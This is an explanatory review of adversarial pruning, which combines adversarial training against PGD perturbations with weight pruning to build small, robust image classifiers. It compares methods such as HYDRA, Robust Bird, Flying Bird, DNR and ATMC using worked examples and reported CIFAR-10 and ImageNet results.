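# Sparse neural networks through adversarial training: methods, benefits and costs

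## Adversarial training and pruning

Adversarial pruning methods combine two older procedures to build neural networks that are small and hard to fool. Adversarial training makes a network classify inputs correctly even after an attacker has altered them slightly. Pruning removes many of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that the network needs less memory and energy. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 50 papers on pruning and robustness and counted 26 methods that aim at both goals. Researchers usually test these methods on image classification.

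### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model gets it wrong. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. For images, it usually caps the change to each pixel value. With ε = 8/255, each red, green or blue value can change by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes do harm. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights are (2, −1, 0.1) and the model answers "yes" when the score is above zero. The input (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) scores 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.25, a correct "yes". If an attacker can change each input value by at most 0.1, the most effective attack lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises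 every value that has a negative one, each by 0.1. The input becomes (0.2, 0.5, 0.4) and the score falls to −0.06, which changes the answer to "no". The drop is 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.1) = 0.31, and no attack within the limit can lower the score further.

The drop grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on how far each input can move stays the same. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a budget of 8/255 can shift a linear score by about 96 times the average absolute weight. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens with 1.6% error. A budget of a quarter of the brightness range raised the error to 99%.

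Deep networks are not linear, so the attacker has no fixed list of weights to read the best perturbation from. The attacker has to search for it, and adversarial training puts that search inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem. For n training inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, weights θ and a loss L that is high when the network is wrong, it reads:

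**min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]**

Here |δᵢ| is the largest change to any single value. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation δᵢ that makes the loss on this input as high as possible. The trainer solves the outer problem by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to attack the inner problem. Take a pixel value of 120, a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. The attack starts from a random perturbation, say +5, so the network sees 125. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, which tells how the loss would change if that value rose a little, and keeps only the sign. If the sign is positive here, the attack adds 2 and the perturbation becomes +7. A second step in the same direction would give +9, which exceeds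 the budget, so the attack cuts it back to +8. This cutting back is the "projection" in the name. All the pixel values move at once in this way, and as a formula one step is:

**δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to the input), −ε, +ε )**

where α is the step size. The attack also keeps each pixel inside the valid range. Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps per image when they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 is a typical recent choice, for instance in the experiments of Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*. Once the attack has finished, the trainer updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent, using the altered images with their true labels. The next batch then faces a fresh attack on the updated network.

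PGD is not guaranteed to find the perturbation with the highest loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not find much worse perturbations, but it is not proof, so the robustness figures may be too high.

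### What the accuracy figures mean

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy varies with the attack, even when the network and budget stay the same. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a single large gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the real one, so researchers now usually report it under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

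Adversarial training tends to reduce clean accuracy somewhat. TRADES, a widely used variant, makes the tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness adjustable. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRADES as adding a term to the loss that pushes the network to give consistent outputs on the clean and altered versions of an input. A setting controls the weight of that term.

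The robust generalisation gap, which Luo and colleagues also use, is robust accuracy on the training data minus robust accuracy on the test data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly even under attack, but reached only 47% robust accuracy on the test set, a gap of about 50 percentage points. Clean test accuracy was about 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalise.

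In robust overfitting, robust test accuracy falls later in training while robust training accuracy continues to rise. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the phenomenon in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In their CIFAR-10 run, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and fell to 48.6% by the end. Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so monitoring it alone would have given no reason to stop training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the effect is much milder at a perturbation budget of 2/255 than at larger budgets. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes robust generalisation as a persistent challenge.

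### Pruning

Pruning a network means choosing a mask m, a list with one entry per weight, where 1 keeps the weight and 0 removes it. If the network has p weights and the target sparsity is s, the mask may contain at most k = p × (1 − s) ones, rounded down. At 90% sparsity, one weight in ten remains. The optimisation problem is to find the mask within this limit that gives the lowest loss when the network runs on θ ⊙ m, the weights θ multiplied entry by entry by the mask.

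Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a real network, since even a toy network of 100 weights has about 17 trillion masks that keep ten of them. Gradient descent does not apply directly either, because each mask entry must be either zero or one. The simplest workaround is magnitude pruning, which ranks the weights by absolute value and removes the smallest. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), a survey, describes it as widely used and often surprisingly effective. The ranking can run within each layer or across the whole network. In the linear example above, magnitude pruning to two weights would remove the weight of 0.1.

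The usual three-step sequence goes back to Han, Pool and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*. They trained a network in full, removed the weights whose size fell below a threshold, and then trained the remaining weights further, a step called fine-tuning. This cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, about 89% sparsity, without losing accuracy on unaltered images. Without fine-tuning, accuracy began to drop when about a third of the weights remained, rather than about a tenth. Fine-tuning also has to start from the surviving weights' trained values, since Han and colleagues found that fresh random values led to worse solutions. The sequence can run once (one-shot pruning) or in several rounds that approach the target sparsity gradually (iterative pruning).

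The benefits of pruning depend on which weights are removed. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. This leaves scattered zeros, and *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) notes that faster computation then often requires special hardware or software. Memory is easier to save, though the device must also store the position of each remaining weight, which added about 16% to the storage for Han and colleagues. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters or channels. A filter is a small grid of weights that a network slides across an image, and a channel is the resulting map. The remaining network is a smaller dense one, which ordinary hardware runs faster, but high sparsity is harder to reach because each removal takes useful weights along with useless ones. Semi-structured pruning, which *PQuantML* (2026) describes, falls between the two. It keeps the pattern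 regular by removing a fixed number of weights from every consecutive group, such as two out of four.

### One formula for both

Adversarial pruning replaces the ordinary loss in the pruning problem with the worst-case loss from adversarial training:

**min over m with at most k ones of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ ⊙ m, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]**

*S2AP* (Piras and colleagues) gives this formula, and *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used the same idea earlier. The weights θ come from adversarial training and stay fixed during the search for the mask. The attack targets the pruned network, so the worst-case perturbation changes with each new mask.

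The linear example is small enough to try every mask that keeps two weights. The table shows the score of the input (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) before and after the worst attack with a budget of 0.1. The score should be above zero.

| Weights kept | Clean score | Largest drop | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 0.1 (no pruning) | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.06 |
| 2, −1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 2, 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
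| −1, 0.1 | −0.35 | 0.11 | −0.46 |

Magnitude pruning selects the second row, which leaves the model open to attack. The formula selects the third, because the weight of −1 lowers the score of this input and also lets an attacker lower it further. The example shows why the two rules can disagree, but a single input can't establish which is better in general. The formula averages over the whole training set, and the weight of −1 may well be useful for other inputs.

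In practice, the three steps remain, and each uses the adversarial loss. *S2AP*, for example, uses 100 epochs (passes through the training data) for adversarial training, 20 for the mask search and 100 for fine-tuning. The search usually learns an importance score for each weight, and the mask keeps the k weights with the highest scores. *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2019) avoids a separate search by minimising the worst-case loss over the weights, with a limit on how many can be nonzero, so that training determines both which weights are nonzero and what their values are.

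### Why the aims belong together and why they may conflict

Pruning can save energy on small devices by reducing memory access. Han and colleagues estimate that reading one 32-bit number takes 640 picojoules from a device's main memory, compared with 5 from the small memory on the chip. Reading a billion weights from main memory twenty times a second would draw 12.8 watts, far more than a phone can spare. Some of these devices are also targets for deception, and Gui and colleagues give the example of biometric checks on mobile phones. An attacker can buy the same model of phone and, if the weights can be read out, compute the gradients that PGD needs. Pruning for clean accuracy alone could leave such a device with a compact network that is easy to fool, and the usual accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

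Robustness seems to need a bigger network, which is a worry when pruning. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the data points, but a robust one also has to keep its boundary away from a small box around every point. A line that passes between the points may cut through many of the boxes. The boundary then has to bend more, which takes more weights to represent.

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) calculated how many straight segments a network's decision boundary needs to separate two classes that lie on concentric circles with radii r₁ and r₂. A network with ReLU activation, which passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero, can only draw a boundary made of such segments. If the boundary must stay at least ε away from both circles, it needs at least π / arccos((r₁ + ε)/(r₂ − ε)) segments. For radii of 1 and 2, that means three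 segments with no safety margin, seven with a margin of 0.4 and twenty with a margin of 0.49. The number of layers and the number of neurons in each limit how many segments a network can draw. Removing whole neurons lowers that limit directly, but the effect of removing scattered weights is less clear.

Experiments with small networks also suggest that adversarial training needs more capacity than ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues began with a digit classifier that had only two filters in its first layer, and kept doubling its size. When trained against PGD, the smallest networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. This is weaker evidence against pruning than it looks, because those networks were small from the start, whereas a pruned network keeps weights from a large one that has already learned the task.

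Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a network of moderate size, roughly the number of training inputs times the number of values in each, can fit its training data robustly. Achieving low robust error on new data can require a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of input values, even when a straight line separates the classes. If the data vary in only a few directions, the exponent shrinks to that smaller number. The result describes the worst case under its assumptions and applies to both dense and sparse networks. It supports the suspicion that robustness requires many weights, but it does not predict what happens when a particular network is cut from ten million weights to one million.

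## When to make the network sparse

Someone who wants a robust network with one million weights can get it in four ways. The simplest is to build a network of that size and train it adversarially from scratch. Another is to train a network of ten million weights adversarially, prune it to 90% sparsity and fine-tune the remaining weights. A third is to run a short search for a good mask early on and then train only the weights that the mask keeps. The last is to start with a sparse network and keep it sparse, while changing which connections it has during training.

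These choices differ mainly in how long they keep the full network. This matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training because each epoch takes much more computation. With ten PGD steps, every training image needs eleven forward and backward passes, ten for the attack and one for the weight update.

### A small network or a pruned one

Earlier experiments had suggested that structured pruning has little benefit in ordinary training, because training the small architecture from scratch worked just as well. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested whether this also holds under adversarial training. They built each network in widths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, where doubling the width doubles the number of filters in every layer, and trained each width from scratch against PGD. They also took wider networks and removed whole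 filters during adversarial training, using an optimisation method called ADMM, until the architecture matched that of a smaller width.

The table shows clean and robust accuracy in per cent for two of the three settings, handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10 photographs. All the pruned networks shown started at width 16.

| Width | MNIST, from scratch | MNIST, pruned | CIFAR-10 ResNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10 ResNet, pruned |
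|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 / 11.4 | 96.2 / 87.8 | 57.2 / 34.4 | 64.2 / 38.0 |
| 2 | 11.4 / 11.4 | 98.1 / 90.0 | 71.2 / 42.5 | 71.8 / 42.9 |
| 4 | 98.2 / 91.4 | 98.9 / 94.8 | 77.4 / 45.0 | 78.9 / 47.2 |
| 8 | 98.9 / 93.5 | 99.0 / 95.4 | 77.3 / 47.3 | 81.8 / 48.0 |

The two smallest digit classifiers failed when trained from scratch, scoring 11.35%, which is what a network gets if it answers "one" for every test digit. Ye and colleagues then tried the smallest one with seven ways of setting the initial weights, several optimisers and ten random seeds each. Nearly all the runs got stuck at the same point, and the few that escaped scored well below the pruned network.

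The pruned network of width 1 reaches 88% robust accuracy, so a network of this size can represent a robust digit classifier. The smallest networks of Mądry and colleagues had the same number of filters but also gave one answer for every image. Their failure therefore came from training, not from a lack of capacity. Gradient descent seems to need the extra weights to find a solution that later works without them.

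Pruning has a much smaller advantage once the small network trains at all. With the ResNet on CIFAR-10, it added 3.6 points of robust accuracy at width 1 and between 0.4 and 2.2 points at the larger widths. Starting from the widest network wasn't always best. For example, the width-1 digit classifier had higher robust accuracy when pruned from width 8 (92.2%) than from width 16. Ye and colleagues made the comparison fair to the small networks by doubling their training time if the loss was still falling. But they chose which checkpoint to report by its loss on the test images, so all the figures are probably slightly too high.

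Sehwag and colleagues made the same comparison for unstructured pruning with their method HYDRA, which learns an importance score for each weight. They used VGG16, an image classifier with about 15 million weights, on CIFAR-10. The dense network had 82.7% clean and 51.9% robust accuracy.

| Sparsity | Sparse from scratch (clean / robust) | Pruned with HYDRA (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74.7 / 45.6 | 80.5 / 49.5 |
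| 95% | 71.5 / 42.3 | 78.9 / 48.7 |
| 99% | 34.4 / 24.6 | 73.2 / 41.7 |

The gap in robust accuracy grows from about 4 points at 90% sparsity to 17 at 99%. Part of the gap may come from longer training, since the pruned network goes through 220 epochs over the three steps. These figures come from PGD attacks with 50 steps and ten restarts. AutoAttack, which is stronger, lowered the robust accuracy of both the dense network and the 95% sparse one by just under four points, so PGD did not overstate the pruned network's robustness more than the dense network's. The runs used 500,000 extra training images, which makes these figures higher than they would be with CIFAR-10 alone.

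Sparse training from scratch reduces robustness more than clean accuracy. When Sehwag and colleagues trained a small network of 460,000 weights at 75% sparsity, it kept 92% of the dense version's clean accuracy but only 74% of the robust accuracy. Against a weaker attacker, limited to 2/255, it kept 79% of the robust accuracy. Larger networks lost less, but their robustness still fell faster than their clean accuracy.

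### Lottery tickets under adversarial training

These results don show whether the pruned network does better because it keeps its trained weights or only because it has the right connections. The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018 for ordinary training, is that a dense network with random initial weights contains a sparse subnetwork, or "winning ticket", that can be trained alone from those initial values to about the accuracy of the whole network. This would suggest that the pruned network needs the right connections and their initial values, rather than the trained ones. The usual way to find a winning ticket is to train the dense network, remove the smallest weights, reset the others to their initial values and repeat. Under adversarial training, each round includes a full set of PGD attacks, so finding the ticket takes far more computation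 than training it.

Ye and colleagues tried a version of this on the digit classifiers. They gave narrow networks the initial weights of wider ones and trained them adversarially. The networks of width 1 stayed stuck in all four cases, and those of width 2 in two out of three. At width 4, the inherited weights gave 94.7% and 91.6% robust accuracy, compared with 91.4% for fresh ones. They concluded that the hypothesis needs more study in the adversarial setting. Their test was hard, though, because the narrow networks were small and dense, whereas a winning ticket normally consists of connections scattered across a large network.

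Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) made a more direct attempt in *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets*. They chose the mask before any training by looking for a sparse network that would learn in the same way as the dense one. If two networks start with the same outputs, and every training step changes both networks' outputs equally, they will end with the same outputs.

To measure how a network responds to a step, Shi and colleagues define the mixed tangent kernel. Its entry for a clean image a and an altered image b tells how much an update on b moves the output for a. It is the product of two gradients, taken with respect to the weights. For a linear model, this is just the sum of the products of the two images' values, counting only inputs whose weights remain. With a = (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) and b = (0.2, 0.5, 0.4), the entry is 0.06 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.46. If the mask removes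 the third weight, it falls to 0.26, and updates on b will move the output for a more slowly. The search looks for the mask that minimises

**(1/N) · ‖f(altered inputs) − fˢ(altered inputs)‖² + (γ²/N²) · ‖Θ − Θˢ‖²**

where f and fˢ are the outputs of the dense and the sparse network, Θ and Θˢ are their kernels, N is the number of training images and γ sets the balance. Each network faces its own altered inputs, and everything is measured at the initial weights.

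If the lowest value that this search can reach is α², then throughout training the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs is at most 4(α + 4Cε)², where ε is the attacker's budget and C depends on how sharply the outputs change with the inputs. The claim that adversarial winning tickets exist is based on this theorem, which holds for very wide, fully connected networks with a squared loss. Even with a perfect mask (α = 0), the bound is 64C²ε², so the guarantee weakens as the attacker's budget grows.

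In the experiments, the tickets were much more robust than those from an earlier method that prunes and trains in rounds. With 1.8% of the weights remaining in a small digit classifier, the new tickets had a robust accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 38.2% for the earlier method. Their clean accuracy was lower, at 87.7% compared with 92.7%.

The full kernel is impractical to compute for larger networks. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues used only its diagonal and reached 46.7% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity. They compare this with 40.1% for a winning ticket that *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) found by repeated pruning and adversarial training. At 95% sparsity the two results were close, at 45.9% and 45.2%. Shi and colleagues present their work as a test of the hypothesis, not as a practical pruning method.

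*Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) goes further and leaves the weights at their random initial values. Training against seven-step PGD adjusts only the importance scores that determine the mask. In the setting that worked best, all the weights in a layer have the same size and differ only in sign, so magnitude pruning could not rank them.

At 80% sparsity, a ResNet-18 with such random weights was only 2.1 points less robust on CIFAR-10 than the same network after dense adversarial training, which reached 50.2% robust accuracy. A larger random network, WideResNet-32, with 10% of its weights kept was 1.1 points more robust than the dense ResNet-18 and had 60% fewer weights. On ImageNet, the outcome depended on the size of the random network. With a budget of 2/255, a random ResNet-101 with a quarter of its weights kept was 3.6 points more robust than a trained dense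 ResNet-18 of similar size, but a random ResNet-50 with 40% kept was 1.9 points less robust. The method failed when the mask had to remove whole channels, presumably because a complete channel of random weights is unlikely to be useful.

The phrase "without any training" is a little misleading, because the mask search needs PGD attacks just as weight training does. Fu and colleagues also found that the search worked best when it started from an adversarially trained network, less well from random weights, and worst from ordinarily trained weights. But even in an ordinarily trained VGG16, Sehwag and colleagues found a mask that kept half of the weights and raised robust accuracy from 0% to 43.5%, compared with 51.9% for dense adversarial training.

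The choice of connections accounts for a large part of a network's robustness, but training the weights adds some more. The main advantage of random weights is that they save storage. Several tasks can share one random network, and each new task needs only a mask of one bit per weight.

### Robust Bird: finding the mask early

A winning ticket saves little training if finding it costs more than training the dense network. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, make the search cheap in two ways. They stop it as soon as the mask settles, and they run it without attacks. Their method, Robust Bird, works as follows:

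1. Train the dense network in the ordinary way, on unaltered images.
2. After each epoch, note which weights magnitude pruning would remove at the target sparsity. This gives a mask, but the network itself stays dense.
3. Compare the new mask with that of the previous epoch by their Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ.
4. When the last few distances are all below a threshold of 0.1, stop and keep the latest mask.
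5. Reset the remaining weights to their initial values and train only these adversarially, for the full 200 epochs.

The threshold is less strict than it may look. If the distance is a share of all entries, two masks at 90% sparsity can differ by at most 0.2, even if they share no connections. A distance of 0.1 then means that half of the kept connections have been replaced within one epoch.

Based on the operation counts that Chen and colleagues report for ResNet-18, the search takes about 2% of the computation of a dense adversarial training run. That is about 50 epochs of ordinary training, each of which takes one eleventh of the computation of an epoch with ten-step PGD.

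Robust Bird can choose which weights to remove without using the adversarial loss. Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100. At 90% sparsity, masks from ordinary training led to 25.8% robust accuracy, against 25.3% for masks from PGD training. At 95%, the figures were 24.8% and 24.4%. They suggest that the main connections form faster in ordinary training. The differences are too small to show that ordinary training finds better masks, but using attacks in this phase did not seem to be worth the extra computation. Ye and colleagues had ruled out pruning before adversarial training because adversarially trained networks have fewer weights near zero. That now looks too pessimistic, at least when connections are pruned individually.

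### Flying Bird: letting the connections change

Robust Bird can't correct a bad mask once the search is over. Flying Bird, from the same paper, keeps revising it. The network starts with a random mask at the target sparsity, so no dense network is ever trained. A formula sets how many connections each layer gets. Adversarial training then runs as usual, but after every 2,000 weight updates the method swaps some connections:

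1. It removes a share k of the active weights, those with the smallest absolute values.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss for the connections that were not in use. An absent connection is a weight of zero, and its gradient tells how quickly the loss would fall if the weight moved away from zero.
3. It adds the connections with the largest gradients, as many as it has just removed, and starts them at zero.

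Suppose a layer has 1,000 possible connections and uses 100 of them. Each swap replaces a share k of the connections in use. With k = 50%, a swap removes the 50 connections with the smallest weights and adds 50 of the 900 unused ones. Over the course of training, k falls from 50% to zero, so early training changes many connections and later training mostly adjusts weights. A run of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 includes about 35 swaps.

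Flying Bird+ also lets the number of connections change. After each epoch, it measures the robust generalisation gap and the robust loss on validation images. If the gap has widened in most of the last five epochs, which is a sign of overfitting, it removes more weights than it adds. If the validation loss has stopped improving, which can mean that the network is too small, it adds more than it removes. The target sparsity is therefore only a starting point. With a target of 80%, the final network needed half as many operations per image as the one from plain Flying Bird, so it must have ended up much sparser than 80%.

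The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, with twenty-step PGD as the attack. "Best" refers to the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the validation images and "end" to the final checkpoint. The gap is the robust generalisation gap in percentage points. The last column compares the number of training operations with the dense network's.

| Network | Robust, best | Robust, end | Clean, best | Gap | Operations |
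|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.1 | 43.6 | 81.2 | 38.8 | 100% |
| Smaller dense network | 46.8 | 45.5 | 77.1 | 13.9 | 3% |
| Random mask | 47.1 | 45.0 | 75.3 | 15.1 | 10% |
| Random mask, layer shares from a formula | 49.7 | 48.1 | 81.1 | 16.0 | 18% |
| SynFlow (mask chosen before training) | 50.1 | 48.0 | 81.2 | 14.7 | 20% |
| One-shot magnitude pruning | 49.3 | 46.1 | 78.0 | 19.1 | 114% |
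| Robust Bird | 49.1 | 46.6 | 78.0 | 16.6 | 17% |
| Flying Bird | 51.0 | 48.1 | 79.6 | 20.1 | 18% |
| Flying Bird+ | 50.9 | 49.3 | 80.0 | 15.2 | 9% |

Robust overfitting, the drop from the second column to the third, shrinks from 7.5 points in the dense network to 2.5 with Robust Bird and 1.6 with Flying Bird+. At the end of training, Flying Bird+ is almost six points more robust than the dense network. But the dense network's best checkpoint reaches 51.1%, slightly more than Flying Bird+. Compared with a well-monitored dense run, the sparse network is smaller and needs less computation for training, but it isn't more robust. The exception is Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity, which was more robust by only 0.6 points.

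The robust generalisation gap is a poor guide on its own. The smaller dense network has the narrowest gap in the table but also the lowest robust accuracy. The gap is narrow because the network fits the training images badly, so its accuracy has less room to fall on new ones.

Robust Bird is also less impressive than the comparison with the dense network suggests. Chen and colleagues compared it at 90% sparsity with SynFlow, which picks its mask without training or data, and with a random mask that keeps a sensible share of the weights in each layer. Both were more robust than Robust Bird in three of the four combinations of network and dataset, with nearly the same amount of computation. The exception was VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. How many weights each layer keeps may therefore matter more than which ones an early search picks.

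On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, Flying Bird+ started at 80% sparsity and reduced the gap from 54.6 to 20.1 points with 13% of the dense network's training operations. Its best robust accuracy was 26.7%, compared with 26.9% for the dense network. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, Flying Bird+ reached 47.1% at its best checkpoint, and the dense network reached 47.4%. At the end of training, Flying Bird+ was ahead, with 44.1% compared with 41.6%.

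How much pruning reduces overfitting depends on how many weights are left. At 40% sparsity, ResNet-18 with Flying Bird+ overfitted as much as the dense network. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Robust Bird slightly increased overfitting at 80% sparsity, from 5.6 to 6.0 points, and reduced it only at 90%. The much wider WideResNet-34-10 overfitted by 7.9 points without pruning, and by 8.5 points at 80% sparsity and 7.3 at 90% with Flying Bird+. At 80% sparsity, it apparently still has enough weights to overfit 45,000 images.

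These figures come from the inventors of the methods, but Flying Bird has also been retested independently. The operation counts assume hardware that can skip every removed weight.

The results agree with those of Sehwag and colleagues more than they first seem to. Both groups found that a sparse network trained from scratch with a fixed mask loses several points of robust accuracy at 90% sparsity. Flying Bird recovers most of that loss by changing the connections during training, and it doesn't need a dense network.

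### Other ways to prune during training

Dynamic network rewiring (DNR), an earlier method from *A Tunable Robust Pruning Framework Through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs* (Kundu, Nazemi and colleagues, 2020), also moves connections during a single training run. It removes the smallest weights after each epoch, then regrows connections according to momentum, a running average of recent gradients that is less erratic than the gradient of a single batch. Layers with more momentum receive more of the regrown weights, so the user sets only the overall sparsity. The loss counts clean and altered images equally. It also penalizes moving weights away from their values at the start of the epoch, and this penalty added two to three points of robust accuracy.

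DNR can also remove whole channels, but it reaches much lower sparsity than when it removes individual weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, it removed about 95% of VGG16's weights individually, and the pruned network scored 51.7% clean and 14.5% robust accuracy, slightly above the dense network's 50.9% and 13.9%. Removing channels eliminated only about 31% of the weights at close to the dense network's accuracy. Kundu and colleagues tested with single-step attacks and PGD but not AutoAttack, and they chose checkpoints by clean accuracy, so their robustness figures are not directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues.

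Bayesian connectivity sampling, which Özdenizci and Legenstein introduced in 2021, draws connections during training from a distribution learned under the adversarial loss, while keeping their total number fixed. Each connection has a fixed sign and a trainable size. *Balance is Essence* (2023) describes the update as pruning the weights that have become negative and growing new ones at random. Random regrowth is less targeted than the regrowth in Flying Bird or DNR, but it avoids computing gradients for all the unused connections.

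TwinRep, a method from 2023, keeps every connection for most of training but changes how the network stores its weights. It writes each weight w as a product of two trainable numbers, a and b, and prunes by the size of the product. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the trainable numbers. For a given w, the smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/2 is |w|, so the penalty acts on the absolute value of the weight. This pushes unimportant weights to zero, whereas ordinary weight decay only makes them small, so pruning disturbs the network less. After training, a and b merge into one weight again, so the finished network is no larger than any other at the same sparsity.

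### Which choice suits which user

Pruning a large robust network is the best-supported choice for very high sparsity. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA kept 41.7% robust accuracy, compared with 24.6% for training from scratch. Chen and colleagues did not go above 95%. Pruning is also the obvious choice for someone who already has a robust dense network, or who needs several sizes for different devices, since one dense network can be pruned to each size. Otherwise it takes a lot of compute, because HYDRA requires 100 epochs of dense adversarial training before pruning starts, and the mask search adds 20 more.

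S2AP still follows this sequence. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) describes the same steps for spiking networks, whose neurons exchange brief pulses.

If the budget does not allow a dense adversarial run, Flying Bird is the stronger candidate at 80% to 95% sparsity. At 95%, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.6%, 1.5 points below that of the dense network. The plain version is better for a device with a strict memory limit, because the final size of Flying Bird+ is hard to predict. Neither version fully solves the memory problem during training, because each swap needs gradients for the absent connections, and the intermediate results stored for every image take up the same space however sparse the weights are. If even an occasional full set of gradients is too large for memory, random regrowth is an alternative.

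A fixed mask is easier to implement than connections that change during training. To choose one, SynFlow or a random mask with a well-chosen share of connections in each layer seems at least as sensible as Robust Bird, which has to store and train the dense network during its search.

Training a small dense network from scratch makes sense when speed on ordinary hardware matters most and the network isn't tiny. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, this option needed by far the least computation, at 3% of the full dense network's operations, but it was about four points less robust than Flying Bird with the same number of weights. Ye and colleagues' results with ResNets suggest that pruning filters from a wider network recovers only a small part of such a loss, except at the smallest widths. If a small network gives the same answer for every image, a longer run or a new random seed probably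 won't fix it, and pruning a wider network is the better remedy.

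## Which weights to remove

Robust Bird and Flying Bird both remove the smallest weights, although large weights may be more useful to an attacker than small ones. Other methods use the adversarial loss to help choose which weights to remove. These methods differ in whether they train the weights while choosing and in how they set the number of weights each layer keeps.

### When the criteria disagree

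Suppose a linear model can keep only one of two weights. Each weight multiplies its own feature, a number in the input, and both move the score towards the correct answer. The attacker can lower each feature by at most 0.25. The table shows what each weight adds to the margin, the distance between the score and the point where the answer changes.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 2.0 | 0.6 |
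| Strength of the feature | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Added to the clean margin | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Added to the margin under attack | 0.10 | 0.39 |

Magnitude pruning keeps weight A because it is larger than B. Pruning by clean loss also keeps A, because A adds slightly more to the clean margin. Pruning by adversarial loss keeps B, because an attack reduces each weight's contribution by the weight's size times the attack budget, which is 0.50 for A and 0.15 for B.

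Which weight to keep depends on the attacker's budget. Below about 0.04, A adds more than B even under attack, and above 0.3, A does more harm than good. At a budget of 0.25, A would be a poor defence even if fine-tuning made it larger, because each unit of weight on A's feature adds only 0.05 under attack, compared with 0.65 for B's.

In a deep network, a weight's contribution depends on which other weights remain, so it can't be calculated separately for each weight. Choosing which weights to remove therefore requires trying out masks or training the network under a sparsity limit.

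### Training under a limit

Gui and colleagues chose to train under a limit. Their method, ATMC (adversarially trained model compression), combines pruning with two other ways to shrink a network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W, and ATMC writes this matrix as

**W = UV + C, with at most k nonzero entries in U, V and C, added up over all layers**

The product UV can store regular patterns with few nonzero entries. A 100 by 100 matrix whose rows are all multiples of one row can have 10,000 nonzero entries, but UV can represent it with 200 by storing the shared row in V and the 100 multipliers in one column of U. C then corrects individual entries that do not fit the pattern. Ordinary pruning is the special case in which U and V are zero.

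ATMC also limits each matrix to 2ᵇ different nonzero values. With b = 8, that is 256 values, so a device can store an 8-bit code for each entry instead of a 32-bit number. The values need not be evenly spaced, because training chooses them.

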